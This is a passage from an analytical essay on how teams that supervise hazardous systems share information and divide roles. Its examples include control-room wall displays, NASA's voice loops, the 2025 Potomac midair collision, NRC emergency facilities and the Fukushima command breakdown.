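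Small samples also make differences hard to detect. In the experiment with the tiled overview, accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. If the differences between conditions varied about as much, a test with 13 operators would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of about 12 points, or nearly four questions out of 30. The experiment could miss a smaller effect that might matter in an emergency.

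Some of the expected benefit of a wall display comes from helping crews deal with rare events. Suppose an operator makes a serious slip in one session out of 20, and a wall display makes a colleague more likely to notice it. A study with 12 sessions has a 54 per cent chance of containing no such slip (0.95¹²). Researchers could instead ask one crew member to make a prearranged error and time how long the others take to spot it. They should compare a wall overview with the same overview on every desk, and with no overview, to find out whether the wall itself helps.

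Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports a modest case for shared displays. They seem most likely to help a busy crew facing an unexpected fault, and least likely to help people who have time to talk or only need to look up a figure. In a plant that already has good workstations, a large screen alone probably won't make crews noticeably better.

### What belongs on the wall

The operators whom Braseth and Fernandes interviewed wanted the display to show reactor power, water level, pressure and whether the reactor had shut down in an emergency. They also asked for safety information and the first alarms in a sequence, which can help them distinguish the original fault from its consequences. Some feared that adding more would overload them, while others said the more information, the better. Bolstad and Endsley's results support the concern about overload, at least when people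 are busy.

A designer can decide what to include by asking what each person needs to know from a colleague's screen to do their own job. In the air defence game, the officer needed to know only how reliable the sensors were and the order in which aircraft would arrive, not the commander's whole radar picture. In a nuclear plant, the turbine operator might need to know that the reactor operator is about to reduce power, but not the position of every control rod.

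The operators' list covers the plant but not what their colleagues are doing. If a wall display is to replace what people could once see by looking across the room, it has to show some of that too. It might show which valves are under manual control, which equipment is out for maintenance and which procedure the crew is following. NUREG-0700, the US regulator's guide to reviewing control-room displays, lists awareness of crew members' actions as one purpose of a group display, but the experiments have hardly tested this.

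Much of the space on a wall display should show changes over time. Operators praised trend graphs and a half-circle graph that compared flow in with flow out, and some wanted a countdown timer to help them predict what would happen next. The flow graph suits a wall particularly well because a supervisor at the back of the room can see that a vessel is gaining liquid without having to read any figures.

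The wall display's layout should stay fixed, so that people learn where to look, and operators should make changes only at their workstations. NUREG-0700 advises that individuals should not be able to alter a group display. Otherwise, one person could remove a reading that someone else is relying on. In an unforeseen accident, however, a fixed display may not show the most important reading. Some operators asked for a space where they could display a long trend graph of their choice, which would be a sensible exception if the rest of the layout stayed in place.

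Text has to be readable from the farthest seat where someone needs it. If a 5-millimetre character is comfortable to read at 60 centimetres, the same character needs to be 5 centimetres high at 6 metres. Several operators liked to stand while using the display, but others worried that this would block their colleagues' view, so designers should keep essential readings above head height.

Colours and symbols should mean the same on the wall as on the workstations. Both NUREG-0700 and ISO 11064, the international standard for control centres, recommend this, and operators asked for it too. The experiment with the tiled display is poor evidence for the rule, but the reasoning behind the rule is strong. If red means "running" on the wall and "alarm" on the desk, an operator under pressure may misread a healthy pump as a failed one. Matching the colours takes little work when a plant designs both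 displays together, but it is harder when a plant adds a wall display to an old control room, where the existing panels and the workstations may already use different codes. The plant then has to decide which convention to keep and retrain the operators who are used to the other.

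## Dividing watching, deciding and acting among roles

A wall display can show the whole crew the state of a plant, but it seldom shows them what their colleagues are doing. During Space Shuttle flights, controllers at NASA's mission control in Houston learned much of this by listening over headsets to several conversations at once, including some they were not allowed to join.

*Voice Loops as Cooperative Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Watts, Woods and colleagues, 1996) described how this worked. Two of the six authors were flight controllers. The other four watched more than 130 hours of simulations, covering 27 missions, and parts of four real missions, and interviewed controllers during quiet periods. The simulations took place in the real control rooms with a full team of controllers and astronauts, and each included several failures.

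### The front room and the back rooms

The flight director is ultimately responsible for decisions about the shuttle's operation. About 20 flight controllers support the director in the front room, the one seen on television. Each looks after one system, such as the electrical or mechanical equipment, and recommends what to do when something goes wrong with it.

Every front-room controller also supervises specialists in a back room elsewhere in the building. Some stay in constant contact with the front room, and others supply extra information when a fault occurs. The specialists look for patterns in the data, diagnose faults and work out what a fault means for the mission. They also have more detailed instruments. For example, the mechanical systems controller's screen updates once a second, but her back room has paper strip charts that update much more often, so the staff there can spot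 subtle trends she would miss.

This arrangement gives each system to people who know it well, but it also leads to the keyhole effect, because controllers normally display data only from their own system. A failed power supply can disturb equipment that several other controllers are responsible for, and each of them may at first see only some strange readings.

### Who may listen and who may speak

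A voice loop is an audio channel that many people hear and only some may speak on. Each front-room controller usually monitored at least four:

| Loop | Who listens | Who speaks | What they talk about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight director | All flight controllers and many support teams | The flight director and the front-room controllers | Serious problems, decisions and changes of plan, in brief |
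| Air-to-ground | The front room and nearly everyone in the back rooms | The astronauts and one controller, the CAPCOM | Messages between the ground and the shuttle |
| Front-to-back (one for each front-room controller) | That controller and the back room, and sometimes the flight director | That controller and the back room | Readings and possible causes, in detail |
| Conference | Controllers whose systems overlap | The same controllers | Shared problems (the loop is often silent) |

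The CAPCOM is usually an astronaut and sits beside the flight director, so the two can agree on a message face to face. Having only one person speak to the crew in orbit protects them from constant interruptions.

Rules about speaking are much stricter than rules about listening. Watts and colleagues consider listening in to be the loops' most important function. A controller who reports a fault to the flight director also informs everyone else in mission control. With email, the controller would have to remember who needed to know and wait for them to read the message. The loops also help people choose when to interrupt. A controller with a question can first listen to a colleague's loop to judge whether the colleague is too busy to answer.

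To an outsider, several loops playing at once sound like noise. Controllers cope by turning down the less relevant loops, answering calls immediately and speaking in dense abbreviations. During one launch, the mechanical systems controller began to report a small hydraulic leak just as another controller announced a milestone on a different loop. The flight director asked him to repeat the report. He repeated it and added that the leaking system would probably last until the main engines shut down. By then the other controllers had also heard about the leak and were asking their back rooms how it would affect their equipment.

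### Tracing an electrical failure by ear

On another occasion the mechanical systems controller saw her data change abruptly and used all four loops to find out why. She listened to the air-to-ground loop in case the astronauts had noticed anything odd, and to the flight director's loop in case other controllers were seeing strange data. On the conference loop she warned a controller with a related system that hers was behaving abnormally. Meanwhile, she went through the readings with her back room on the fourth loop.

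Eventually she heard the electrical controller tell the flight director that a bus, which distributes power to other equipment, had failed. That could explain her readings. She asked the electrical controller on the conference loop whether he would get the bus working again, and discussed the consequences with her staff.

The electrical controller had not addressed his report to her. If he had told only his superior, the news would have reached her only when one of them remembered that her equipment used that bus. Until then, her back room might have kept looking for a mechanical fault that did not exist.

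People working in one room can get a similar benefit without headsets. Paul Luff, Christian Heath and David Greatbatch studied control rooms on the London Underground, where controllers change train schedules during a crisis. According to Watts and colleagues' account of the study, a controller making changes talks aloud, apparently to himself, and colleagues nearby can pick out the changes that affect their own trains without interrupting him. This works only within earshot, while voice loops cover several rooms and let each listener choose what to hear.

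### What a summary leaves out

Reports become less detailed as they move up the hierarchy. If a fuel line freezes, the mechanical controller works this out from its temperature and pressure. She discusses the figures with her back room, but tells the flight director only that the line has frozen and what she recommends. The other controllers hear this too, so they can use her conclusion immediately without interpreting readings from equipment they don't know.

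A short conclusion can also hide weak evidence. At Three Mile Island, nothing in the report that the relief valve was shut showed that it might be based on a misleading light. In mission control, the flight director can partly guard against this by listening to the front-to-back loop, which lets the director follow the reasoning behind a recommendation without interrupting anyone. Listening takes attention away from other systems, so the director can check only a few recommendations this way.

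Watts and colleagues explain convincingly how the loops help, but they did not compare mission control with a similar team that worked without them. Part of their evidence that the loops work is how long they have been in use. They also did not count the messages that controllers missed, so their study cannot show how many loops a person can follow without missing important messages.

### Weighing specialists' advice

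A flight director depends on advice from people who know more about each system. In 1995 John Hollenbeck, an American management researcher, and his colleagues proposed a theory of decisions in such teams, where expertise is spread among the members and a leader decides. According to the theory, a team's accuracy depends mainly on:

- **Team informity:** how much of the relevant information the members have.
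- **Staff validity:** how closely the members' recommendations match the right answer.
- **Hierarchical sensitivity:** how well the leader weights each member's recommendation.

Suppose a flight director asks two engineers how many minutes a leaking hydraulic system will last. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The first engineer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 minute and the second's have one of 2 minutes. If the director gives the first engineer's estimate a weight w and the second's a weight 1 − w, the standard deviation of the combined error is:

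√(w² × 1² + (1 − w)² × 2²)

The best weights are proportional to 1 divided by the square of each engineer's standard deviation, so here they are 80 per cent for the first and 20 per cent for the second. If the first engineer loses some of her data and the standard deviation of her errors rises to 3 minutes, the best weights become 31 and 69 per cent.

| Weights (first engineer / second engineer) | Combined error, both fully informed | Combined error, first engineer missing data |
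|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 1.00 minutes | 3.00 minutes |
| 80 / 20 | 0.89 minutes | 2.43 minutes |
| 50 / 50 | 1.12 minutes | 1.80 minutes |
| 31 / 69 | 1.42 minutes | 1.66 minutes |

When both engineers are fully informed, giving them equal weight is worse than ignoring the weaker one. But if the stronger engineer has lost her data, a director who has learned to trust her and doesn't know about the loss does worse than one who weights both equally. Leaders therefore need to know what information their advisers currently have, as well as how good their advice usually is.

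Hollenbeck and his colleagues tested the theory with teams that judged the threat from simulated aircraft, and found that the three factors helped explain which teams decided more accurately. This is not very surprising, since a leader who receives good advice and weights it well is unlikely to be far wrong. The theory is more useful for diagnosing whether a team has poor information, which calls for better displays or communication, or a leader who listens to the wrong person, which calls for a different remedy.

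### Experiments with separated teams and checklist readers

The loops connect people in different rooms, so it would be useful to know what people lose by working apart. *Virtuality in Human Supervisory Control*, by Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, compared 12 teams that sat together with 12 whose members worked apart and communicated by telephone and video. After an hour of training, each team of four ran a simulated gas network for about an hour, with each member controlling one of four areas. Demand changed without warning, and changes to the total flow brought heavy financial penalties, so the cheapest solution was for one area to take less gas when another needed more.

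The teams that sat together came significantly closer to the lowest possible cost. Based on the reported statistics, location accounted for about a fifth of the variation in cost that display type did not explain. The two groups made similar numbers of control actions, so the teams that sat together apparently coordinated their actions better. Six of the 12 separated teams had periods with no communication, while none of the teams that sat together did.

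This result supports putting people in the same room when their actions have to fit together. It is weaker evidence against remote teams with good voice loops, because these teams had telephones instead. People have to know there is something to discuss before they make a call, but the mechanical controller in Houston overheard a report that nobody had thought to give her. The participants were also volunteers recruited at a university, and experienced crews may be better at keeping in touch.

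In a medical emergency, the leader has to examine the patient, direct the others and remember the treatment steps. A written checklist can help the leader remember the steps, but a busy leader may forget to look at it. Amanda Burden, an anaesthetist, and her colleagues tried giving one person the job of reading the checklist aloud. In their small pilot study, teams managed rare simulated emergencies better with a reader. In a larger 2013 trial of checklists themselves, Alexander Arriaga and colleagues found that operating-theatre teams missed far fewer essential steps in simulated crises when they had checklists.

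Arriaga's trial compared having a checklist with relying on memory, so it is stronger evidence for checklists than for readers. In both studies, the researchers also chose emergencies that the checklists covered. A reader helps a team complete a procedure, but someone else still has to ask whether it is the right one. The crew at Three Mile Island followed its training against overfilling the system, and reading those instructions aloud would have reinforced the mistake.

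### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident, and its report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes in detail how the people involved divided the work of keeping aircraft apart.

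In the airport's control tower, a local controller handles aeroplanes landing or taking off, and a helicopter controller handles helicopters passing through. An assistant watches for conflicts, and an operations supervisor oversees them all and may combine the two controllers' jobs. That day, someone had combined the jobs at 3:40 p.m. One person was still doing both at 8:48 p.m., although under the tower's rules the jobs should normally be separate until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays.

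The jet was approaching runway 1 from the south, like most of the traffic that evening. The controller asked its crew to land on the shorter runway 33 instead, which would leave more room for departures on runway 1. They agreed. To reach runway 33 the jet had to circle east of the river and then cross the route that the helicopter was following. The last two minutes went as follows:

- **8:46:02.** The controller told the helicopter crew about a jet "circling" to runway 33. Radio interference removed the word "circling". The instructor pilot replied at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which made his crew responsible for seeing the jet and avoiding it. The controller approved.
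- **8:47:33.** An automatic conflict alert went off in the tower.
- **8:47:39.** The controller asked whether the helicopter crew had the jet in sight. Three seconds later he told them to pass behind it, but one of the pilots was pressing a transmit switch and blocked most of the instruction.
- **8:47:44.** The instructor pilot said that he had an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation again. The controller approved again.
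- **8:47:59.** The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the maximum altitude for the helicopter's route.

Each person had part of the picture:

| Who | What they could see or hear | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Local controller | Both aircraft on radar and from the window, and both crews on the radio | That the helicopter crew had probably picked out the wrong aeroplane |
| Assistant controller | The same displays, and both radio frequencies | The converging paths, while she wrote notes about helicopters |
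| Supervisor | The view from the tower, and the controller's transmissions on a loudspeaker | The growing traffic and the conflict |
| Helicopter crew | Distant lights through night-vision goggles, and the controller through static | "Circling", "pass behind", and everything the jet's crew said on the radio |
| Jet crew | City lights, the controller's calls to the helicopter, and a cockpit warning of traffic | The helicopter's replies, and the helicopter itself until about a second before impact |

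When the instructor pilot first said that he could see the jet, it was 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five aeroplanes approaching from the south. They would have looked like a tight cluster of lights through goggles. The NTSB concluded that he had not identified the right one. He probably expected the jet to land on runway 1, as over nine in ten arrivals from the south did. Six seconds before the collision he asked the other pilot to move left, which would have taken them away from traffic for runway 1, but the jet was coming from the left.

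Visual separation moves the job of avoiding a collision from the controller, who has radar, to the pilot, who relies on what he can see from the cockpit. It had become routine at this airport. A former manager told investigators that the tower relied on pilots to separate themselves "99% of the time". An Army instructor admitted that he sometimes reported traffic in sight before he had found it, because otherwise he might have to wait. In Hollenbeck's terms, the controller gave full weight to a report that had nearly always been good enough, without knowing that the pilot was missing a crucial word.

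Pilots usually repeat an instruction so that the controller can check they have understood it. The instructor pilot's last reply did not repeat the instruction to pass behind the jet, because he had not heard it. The controller could have taken this as a warning, but he had little time to think about it, and another pilot called him seconds later.

The two crews also used different radio frequencies. Both could hear the controller, but neither could hear the other's replies. On a voice loop, the jet's crew would have heard the helicopter pilot claim to see them and might have looked for the helicopter. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the Board, explains that separate frequencies reduced congestion and made it easier to split the controllers' jobs again. The NTSB therefore asked the Federal Aviation Administration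 (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, to evaluate the benefits and risks of a single frequency whenever the jobs are combined, rather than to adopt one outright. That caution seems right, since more voices on one frequency would also mean more blocked messages.

### What the Board said about staffing

Although the tower had fewer staff than its target, a staff shortage that night did not cause the two jobs to be combined. Three fully qualified controllers were on a break during the accident, and the NTSB concluded that the supervisor could have separated the jobs.

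Investigators could not determine why somebody first combined them, because the tower no longer required supervisors to record the reason, according to the final report. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reported testimony from a former operations manager that the helicopter controller had been training someone and needed to discuss the session afterwards. That would explain how the arrangement started, but not why it lasted another five hours. A different supervisor was on duty at the time of the accident.

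The NTSB concluded that the combined jobs should have been separate, and that a dedicated helicopter controller might have given the crew an earlier and more useful warning. About 90 seconds before the collision, the local controller was responsible for 12 aircraft, five of them helicopters. Radio calls took up 72 of the final 120 seconds before the collision. The NTSB listed his workload and the tower team's resulting loss of situation awareness among the causes of the accident.

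A second controller would have had five helicopters to watch instead of 12 aircraft, but could still have accepted the pilot's claim to have the jet in sight. The assistant was already there to help watch, but she was busy taking notes. The NTSB put more emphasis on causes outside the tower that night, including the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and its failure to act on known risks. The NTSB did not blame the combined jobs on a lack of staff, but it did find that the airport's heavy traffic regularly strained the tower's workforce.

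Some of the tower's controllers preferred to combine the jobs when there were few helicopters, because they did not have to coordinate with a colleague. One said that it also helped him build a bigger picture of the traffic. This makes sense when traffic is light, but it is hard to notice when traffic has picked up. Ten to fifteen minutes before the accident, the controller felt "a little overwhelmed" and thought about asking for the jobs to be split, but then a helicopter left the area. The supervisor, who had been in that role for over two hours, later recalled that there had been one helicopter at a time. Controllers could work for at most two hours without a break, but supervisors had no such limit.

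### Fixed jobs and changing people

American emergency services use the Incident Command System, which is designed to let one person hold several roles. Fire agencies in California developed it in the 1970s, after large wildfires in which agencies struggled to work together. An incident commander is in charge, and separate sections handle operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. Each person reports to only one supervisor. If nobody fills a position, its duties stay with the person above, so a single officer can run a small fire and appoint others as it grows.

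The system's advantage is that people from different agencies already know what a planning chief does when they first work together. Its weakness, which the Washington tower shared, is that the commander has to hand over duties before there are too many to manage. An overloaded commander may be slow to notice the need and has little time to brief a newcomer. It would help to decide in advance when duties must be divided. For example, a tower could require separate controllers whenever more than three helicopters are on the frequency. The NTSB asked the FAA for a tool to help supervisors assess such risks, and for limits on supervisors' time in the role.

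The system also limits span of control, the number of people who report directly to one supervisor. The traditional guideline is three to seven, ideally five, but in mission control about 20 controllers report to the flight director. The right number depends on how much attention each person needs. If each of 20 controllers needs the director for 20 seconds in every ten minutes, they take up 400 of the 600 seconds available. If a serious failure doubles that, they need 800 seconds, more than the director has. Mission control can manage a wide span because its controllers give short summaries and sort out many problems on other loops. An organisation that copied the wide span without those habits would probably overload its leader.

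Some teams keep the jobs fixed but change who does them from minute to minute. Katherine Klein and her colleagues (2006) studied a trauma centre where a senior surgeon, a more junior specialist or a trainee could lead the treatment of a badly injured patient. The senior doctor often let a junior lead, stepped in if the patient's condition worsened or the junior seemed unsure, and later handed the lead back. Dynamic delegation, as Klein and her colleagues called this, gives juniors practice while keeping the senior's skill available when the patient needs it. The nurses and technicians could adapt to a change of leader because they knew what any leader was supposed to do.

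The study used observation and interviews, so it can't show whether patients did better than they would have under one permanent leader. Frequent changes of leader could also leave two people each thinking the other is in charge. A team can reduce this risk by saying aloud who is taking over.

A senior surgeon in the trauma room can take back a delegated job more easily than the controller in the tower could. A surgeon who hands over the lead can stay at the bedside, watch the same patient and hear every order. After the controller gave the helicopter crew the job of avoiding the jet, he had to turn to other aircraft, and he could not see which light the pilot was looking at. He could take the job back only by ordering one of the crews to turn, climb or descend. The NTSB concluded that even after the alert had sounded, such an order could have averted the collision if the controller had also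 given the other aircraft's position.

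## Keeping outsiders' needs apart from the experts' work

Many people who don't run a damaged plant still need to know what is happening inside it. A governor must decide whether to evacuate a town, and the regulator must judge whether the operators are coping. The company's managers must find equipment and extra staff, while reporters and residents want to know whether anyone is in danger. The crew has the best information but the least time to share it. Ten three-minute calls from officials take up half an hour of the shift supervisor's time, and each official may hear a slightly different account.

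After outsiders and off-duty staff crowded the control room at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told utilities to give these people other places to work. The NRC's *Functional Criteria for Emergency Response Facilities* (1981) describes those places in detail. A utility could use a different arrangement if it showed that the arrangement met the underlying regulations.

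### Who sits where

| Place | Who works there | What data they have | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room | Licensed operators and the shift supervisor | All the plant's instruments | Operate the reactor |
| Technical support centre, on site | At least 20 of the utility's engineers and managers, and 5 NRC staff | About 60 plant measurements and their recent history, radiation and weather data, drawings and procedures | Advise the operators and manage the rest of the plant's response |
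| Operational support centre, on site | Maintenance and other support staff | Telephone lines to the control room and the technical support centre | Carry out jobs when asked |
| Emergency operations facility, usually within 20 miles | At least 25 people chosen by the utility, 9 from the NRC and 1 from the federal emergency agency | The same data as the technical support centre, plus population figures and evacuation plans | Manage the utility's overall response and recommend how to protect the public |
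| NRC headquarters | Senior officials and analysts | Plant measurements over a planned data link, at least once a minute | Make an independent assessment and give advice |

Only licensed operators may move the reactor's controls, whoever else is present. Calls from the emergency operations facility normally go to the technical support centre, so engineers can answer questions without disturbing the operators. The NRC expected to give orders only in extreme cases, and to give them to the utility's management. State and local officials decide whether to evacuate anyone.

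Engineers who arrive half an hour into an accident need to know how it began. The support centre's computers therefore have to keep at least two hours of data from before the event and 12 hours from after it. Engineers can then look up when the pressure started to fall, for example, without interrupting an operator who is trying to stop it.

The NRC also wanted a safety parameter display, a compact screen that lets operators check the state of the plant without walking round the control room. It covers control of the nuclear reaction, cooling of the core, leaks from the coolant system, radioactivity, and the condition of the containment building. Where practical, the system compares readings from duplicate sensors and marks any that fail the check. Operators are expected to check the display against other instruments.

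The same display appears in the technical support centre and the emergency operations facility, which helps the three groups talk to one another. But a faulty sensor that passes the check will mislead all three at once. Engineers in the support centre can catch the error only if they also study the other measurements and the drawings.

The support centres open only after someone recognises an emergency. Utilities must staff the two on-site centres at an "alert", the second of four levels of severity, and the emergency operations facility at the third. The technical support centre must then be fully operational within 30 minutes. At Three Mile Island, almost three hours passed before supervisors declared an emergency, so a support centre would probably have opened too late to keep the core covered. A crew that has misread its instruments may see no reason to declare an alert sooner.

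The NRC changed its guidance on where to put reporters. In *Clarification of NRC Requirements for Emergency Response Facilities at Each Site*, Eisenhut (1980) asked for press facilities for about 20 people at the emergency operations facility, which was to be about a mile from the reactor. A year later the NRC made press briefings there optional and told utilities to hold any briefings outside the secure area, with separate displays. A more recent draft, the NRC's *NUREG-0654/FEMA-REP-1, Rev.2*, provides for a joint information centre, where staff answer reporters' questions away from the two on-site centres. The staff should be ready within an hour of an alert. The draft also assigns one person to keep the NRC informed and another to deal with state and local agencies.

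### The two-minute walk

The NRC wanted the technical support centre to be within two minutes' walk of the control room, including time at security checkpoints but not time spent putting on protective clothing. At an ordinary walking pace, that is about 170 metres. The NRC explained that telephones had not been good enough for managers and operators to exchange technical information during recent accidents, so they needed to be able to meet face to face.

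In December 1981 Shields Daltroff of the Philadelphia Electric Company objected to a draft guide that NRC inspectors would use to judge these facilities. He complained in *Comments on Draft Nureg-0814, Methodology for Evaluation of Emergency Response Facilities* (Daltroff, 1981) that the two-minute standard had appeared more than a year after the order to build the centres. He said moving existing centres would be an "exorbitant expense", so he wanted the rule to apply only to plants still under construction.

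Daltroff also thought the centres were too large and had too many staff. The draft allowed 75 square feet per person, and he proposed 50. The draft called for 20 to 23 people in the technical support centre and 21 in the emergency operations facility. Covering three eight-hour shifts would take at least 123 people a day, besides the operators and the field teams. Daltroff wrote that there were not enough people.

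Under the draft, control-room staff were to check, during an emergency, that the support centre's communication links worked and that its data were correct. Daltroff's best objection was that this would defeat the purpose of the centres, and he was right. The centres' staff were supposed to relieve the operators of work, but this would have given the operators a new task. He suggested that the support centre's own staff do the checking.

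How close the support centre should be to the control room is harder to judge. Daltroff spoke for one utility that had already spent money on its buildings, but the NRC had no experiment showing that a two-minute walk was better than a five-minute one. It based its argument on bad experiences with telephones, and voice loops like NASA's might have made a longer walk acceptable. Managers in a support centre next door may also walk into the control room too often.

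### Watching through glass

In 1962, NASA's Mercury mission control had a glass-enclosed viewing section behind the flight controllers, with rows of chairs on two levels and standing room at the back, according to a NASA photograph caption. This let visitors watch the room but made it harder for them to interrupt the controllers with questions.

Glass helps keep visitors from interrupting but does little to help them understand what they see. Television viewers of Space Shuttle flights saw the front room but not the back rooms. If a controller was sitting quietly, viewers could not tell whether she had no problem or was listening to four people argue about one. Cameras in the back rooms would have shown more of the work but not explained it. Visitors need a commentator who knows the mission and has no other job at the time.

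An organisation with a gallery may also be tempted to design its wall display for visitors. Large graphics and a countdown clock may impress a minister but take space from readings the crew needs. The NRC avoided this problem by requiring separate displays for press briefings.

### Fukushima, March 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency power supplies. Operators lost lights, instruments and the means to cool the reactors, and three cores were damaged. Parliament and the Cabinet each set up an inquiry. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) drew on hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. The Cabinet's inquiry interviewed 772, according to the Investigation Committee's *Executive Summary of the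 Final Report* (2012).

Japan had planned to keep officials at a distance from the operators. The plant would report to the head office of its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which would inform the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). NISA would then inform the prime minister. A local centre near the plant would coordinate the response and propose evacuations. But the earthquake left that centre without power, and NISA had little information to pass on.

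Communication within TEPCO followed a sensible routine. According to the Investigation Committee's *IV. Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, operators telephoned their readings to a team in the plant's emergency centre, and the team wrote them on whiteboards. The team's leader read the reports out over a microphone. The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, heard them in the room, and head office heard them over a teleconference.

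The prime minister, Naoto Kan, had no such link. On the first afternoon he asked the head of NISA where the plant's emergency generators were and did not get a definite answer. TEPCO sent four people to brief him, expecting them to stay only a short time, but they became its liaison staff, with little more than mobile phones. According to the Investigation Committee's *III. Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, Kan's group first learned of the 12 March explosion at the Unit 1 reactor building from television.

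Kan, his chief cabinet secretary and an adviser telephoned Yoshida themselves. Early on 12 March, Kan travelled to the plant because he thought he could not get an adequate picture from Tokyo. TEPCO's representatives at the Prime Minister's Office also passed on technical advice, such as which reactor should get water first. Yoshida had usually reached the same conclusion already. When he and head office disagreed with the advice, they put it ahead of their own judgement. The Investigation Committee found that this had affected decisions about pumping water into all three damaged reactors.

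That evening, workers began pumping seawater into Unit 1. Head office decided to suspend this because it assumed it needed the prime minister's approval, and he was still discussing the matter with his advisers. The planned separation had failed by then, but according to TEPCO, Yoshida judged the water vital and kept it flowing despite head office's decision.

A second misunderstanding followed on the night of 14 March. Yoshida was considering sending away everyone except those needed to control the reactors. TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, telephoned ministers about an evacuation but did not make clear that essential staff would stay. The ministers thought everyone would leave. At about 4 a.m. Kan summoned Shimizu, who denied that TEPCO planned to abandon the plant. The government and TEPCO then set up a joint headquarters inside TEPCO's head office.

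The National Diet of Japan's commission condemned both the visit and the joint headquarters for disrupting the chain of command. It wanted the operator to be responsible for the reactors and the government for protecting people outside the plant. But it found that Kan's office became more involved partly because the official system had failed to supply information. This suggests that these roles will stay separate only if outsiders get a reliable account of events. Conditions improved on 13 March, when TEPCO sent three more liaison staff with fax machines and computers, a link officials had needed since the first afternoon.

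It is less clear how much harm the intervention did. The commission says the intervention helped make the accident worse, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that, given the poor preparation, nobody could have changed the course of events after the plant lost power. According to TEPCO's later computer analysis, core damage at Unit 1 began at about 6:50 p.m. on 11 March, some 12 hours before Kan reached the plant. His visit cannot have caused that damage, though it did take up Yoshida's time.

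The case for separation rests mostly on accident inquiries like these and on designers' reasoning. Nobody can test how Fukushima would have gone if the prime minister's calls had gone through a support centre, but researchers could test the principle in a simulator. They could give crews the same fault and send outsiders' questions either straight to the supervisor or through a support team. A few callers should have a fact that the crew lacks, because a test with only useless questions would favour separation.

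### What the public needs to see

An operator wants raw readings immediately, including doubtful ones, and enough detail to find the cause of a fault. A resident needs to know whether to leave, where to go and why. A few indicators are enough for that, as long as they keep the same meaning from day to day and come with an explanation.

When the government ordered everyone within 3 kilometres of the Fukushima plant to leave, at 9:23 p.m. on 11 March, only about 20 per cent of residents of the plant's host town knew there had been an accident. Officials widened the zone to 10 and then 20 kilometres within a day, so some families had to move repeatedly. The government's spokesman kept saying that the radiation would have no immediate effect on health, but did not adequately explain why people had to leave. The National Diet of Japan's commission criticised the government for putting detailed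 accuracy ahead of speed, and TEPCO for releasing only confirmed facts. Officials could have published an uncertain warning early and said how they would update it.

Publishing an expert's tool without explanation can mislead people too. Japan's SPEEDI computer system was built to predict where radioactive material would spread, but during the accident it lacked data on how much was escaping. Weeks later, the government's nuclear safety advisers published a map of the plume, which they had estimated by working backwards from later radiation measurements. Many people thought the map dated from the accident and that the government had ignored or hidden it. As with the hurricane cone, viewers needed to know how experts had made the map to judge what it meant.

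A published number can also start to control the experts' decisions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Germany's public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, published an online dashboard of new reported infections per 100,000 residents over seven days. In April 2021, a federal law tied local restrictions to the institute's figures. Districts above 100 for three days in a row had to impose restrictions, including a night-time curfew, and above 165, schools had to stop most in-person teaching. Residents could check the number and anticipate the restrictions, but local health officials could no longer choose a milder response, even if they had other evidence that the situation was improving.

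The number of reported infections also depends on testing. Suppose 400 people catch the virus in a week in a district of 200,000. If tests find 40 per cent of them, the dashboard shows 80 per 100,000 and the curfew does not apply. If wider testing finds 60 per cent, it shows 120 and the curfew applies, although no more people are infected. The rule could penalise a district for testing more widely. A public measure that triggers action should be hard to change without changing the danger itself, and experts need to watch other measures that would show when it has become misleading.

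### Does separation hide mistakes?

Experts who work in private can hide their errors and may miss something an outsider would notice. A rule against all outside questions would have stopped the manufacturer from telephoning to ask about the block valve at Three Mile Island.

Japan's nuclear safety decisions received too little outside scrutiny before the Fukushima accident. According to the National Diet of Japan's commission, the regulator, NISA, neither published nor kept records of its assessments of the plant's tsunami defences, so nobody else could challenge them. NISA and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. Investigators and reporters can examine such decisions in normal times without distracting anyone from an emergency.

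During an accident, outsiders can have wide access to information but only a limited right to interrupt. The NRC gave its staff seats in the technical support centre, a private room for consultation and their own telephone lines. It also allowed for one NRC official in the control room. NRC staff can see much of what the utility's engineers see. If they spot an error, they can raise it with a manager who can judge whether it is urgent enough to interrupt the operators. That manager may dismiss a good question, so observers also need a way to take a serious warning to someone more senior.

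This arrangement depends on observers who are competent and independent. NRC officials wrongly feared a hydrogen explosion at Three Mile Island, which shows that access to data does not guarantee sound judgement. NISA lacked independence because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An observer from NISA might have recognised a mistake at Fukushima but had reasons to keep quiet.

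## Recording who knew, decided and did what

Japan's nuclear regulator kept no records of its tsunami assessments, so nobody could check them afterwards. A plant's computers usually preserve some readings from an accident, but these seldom explain what people did. Investigators at Three Mile Island complained that nobody had kept an audio recording or a detailed log of activity in the control room. They had to rely on witnesses, and Frederick gave two different accounts of why the crew closed the block valve.

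The readings were incomplete too. The alarm printer fell more than two and a half hours behind events, and when it jammed, some alarms were lost. The President's Commission recommended equipment to record all critical measurements continuously. Such equipment would have filled the gaps in the readings, but investigators would still not have known whose idea it was to close the valve.

### Five kinds of record

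To reconstruct a decision fully, an investigator needs five separate records:

| Record | What it can prove alone | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System state | What the sensors measured, and when | Whether the sensors were right and whether anyone looked |
| Commands | Which control someone operated, and when | Whether the equipment obeyed, and what the person intended |
| Screens | What each person had in front of them | Whether they read it or understood it |
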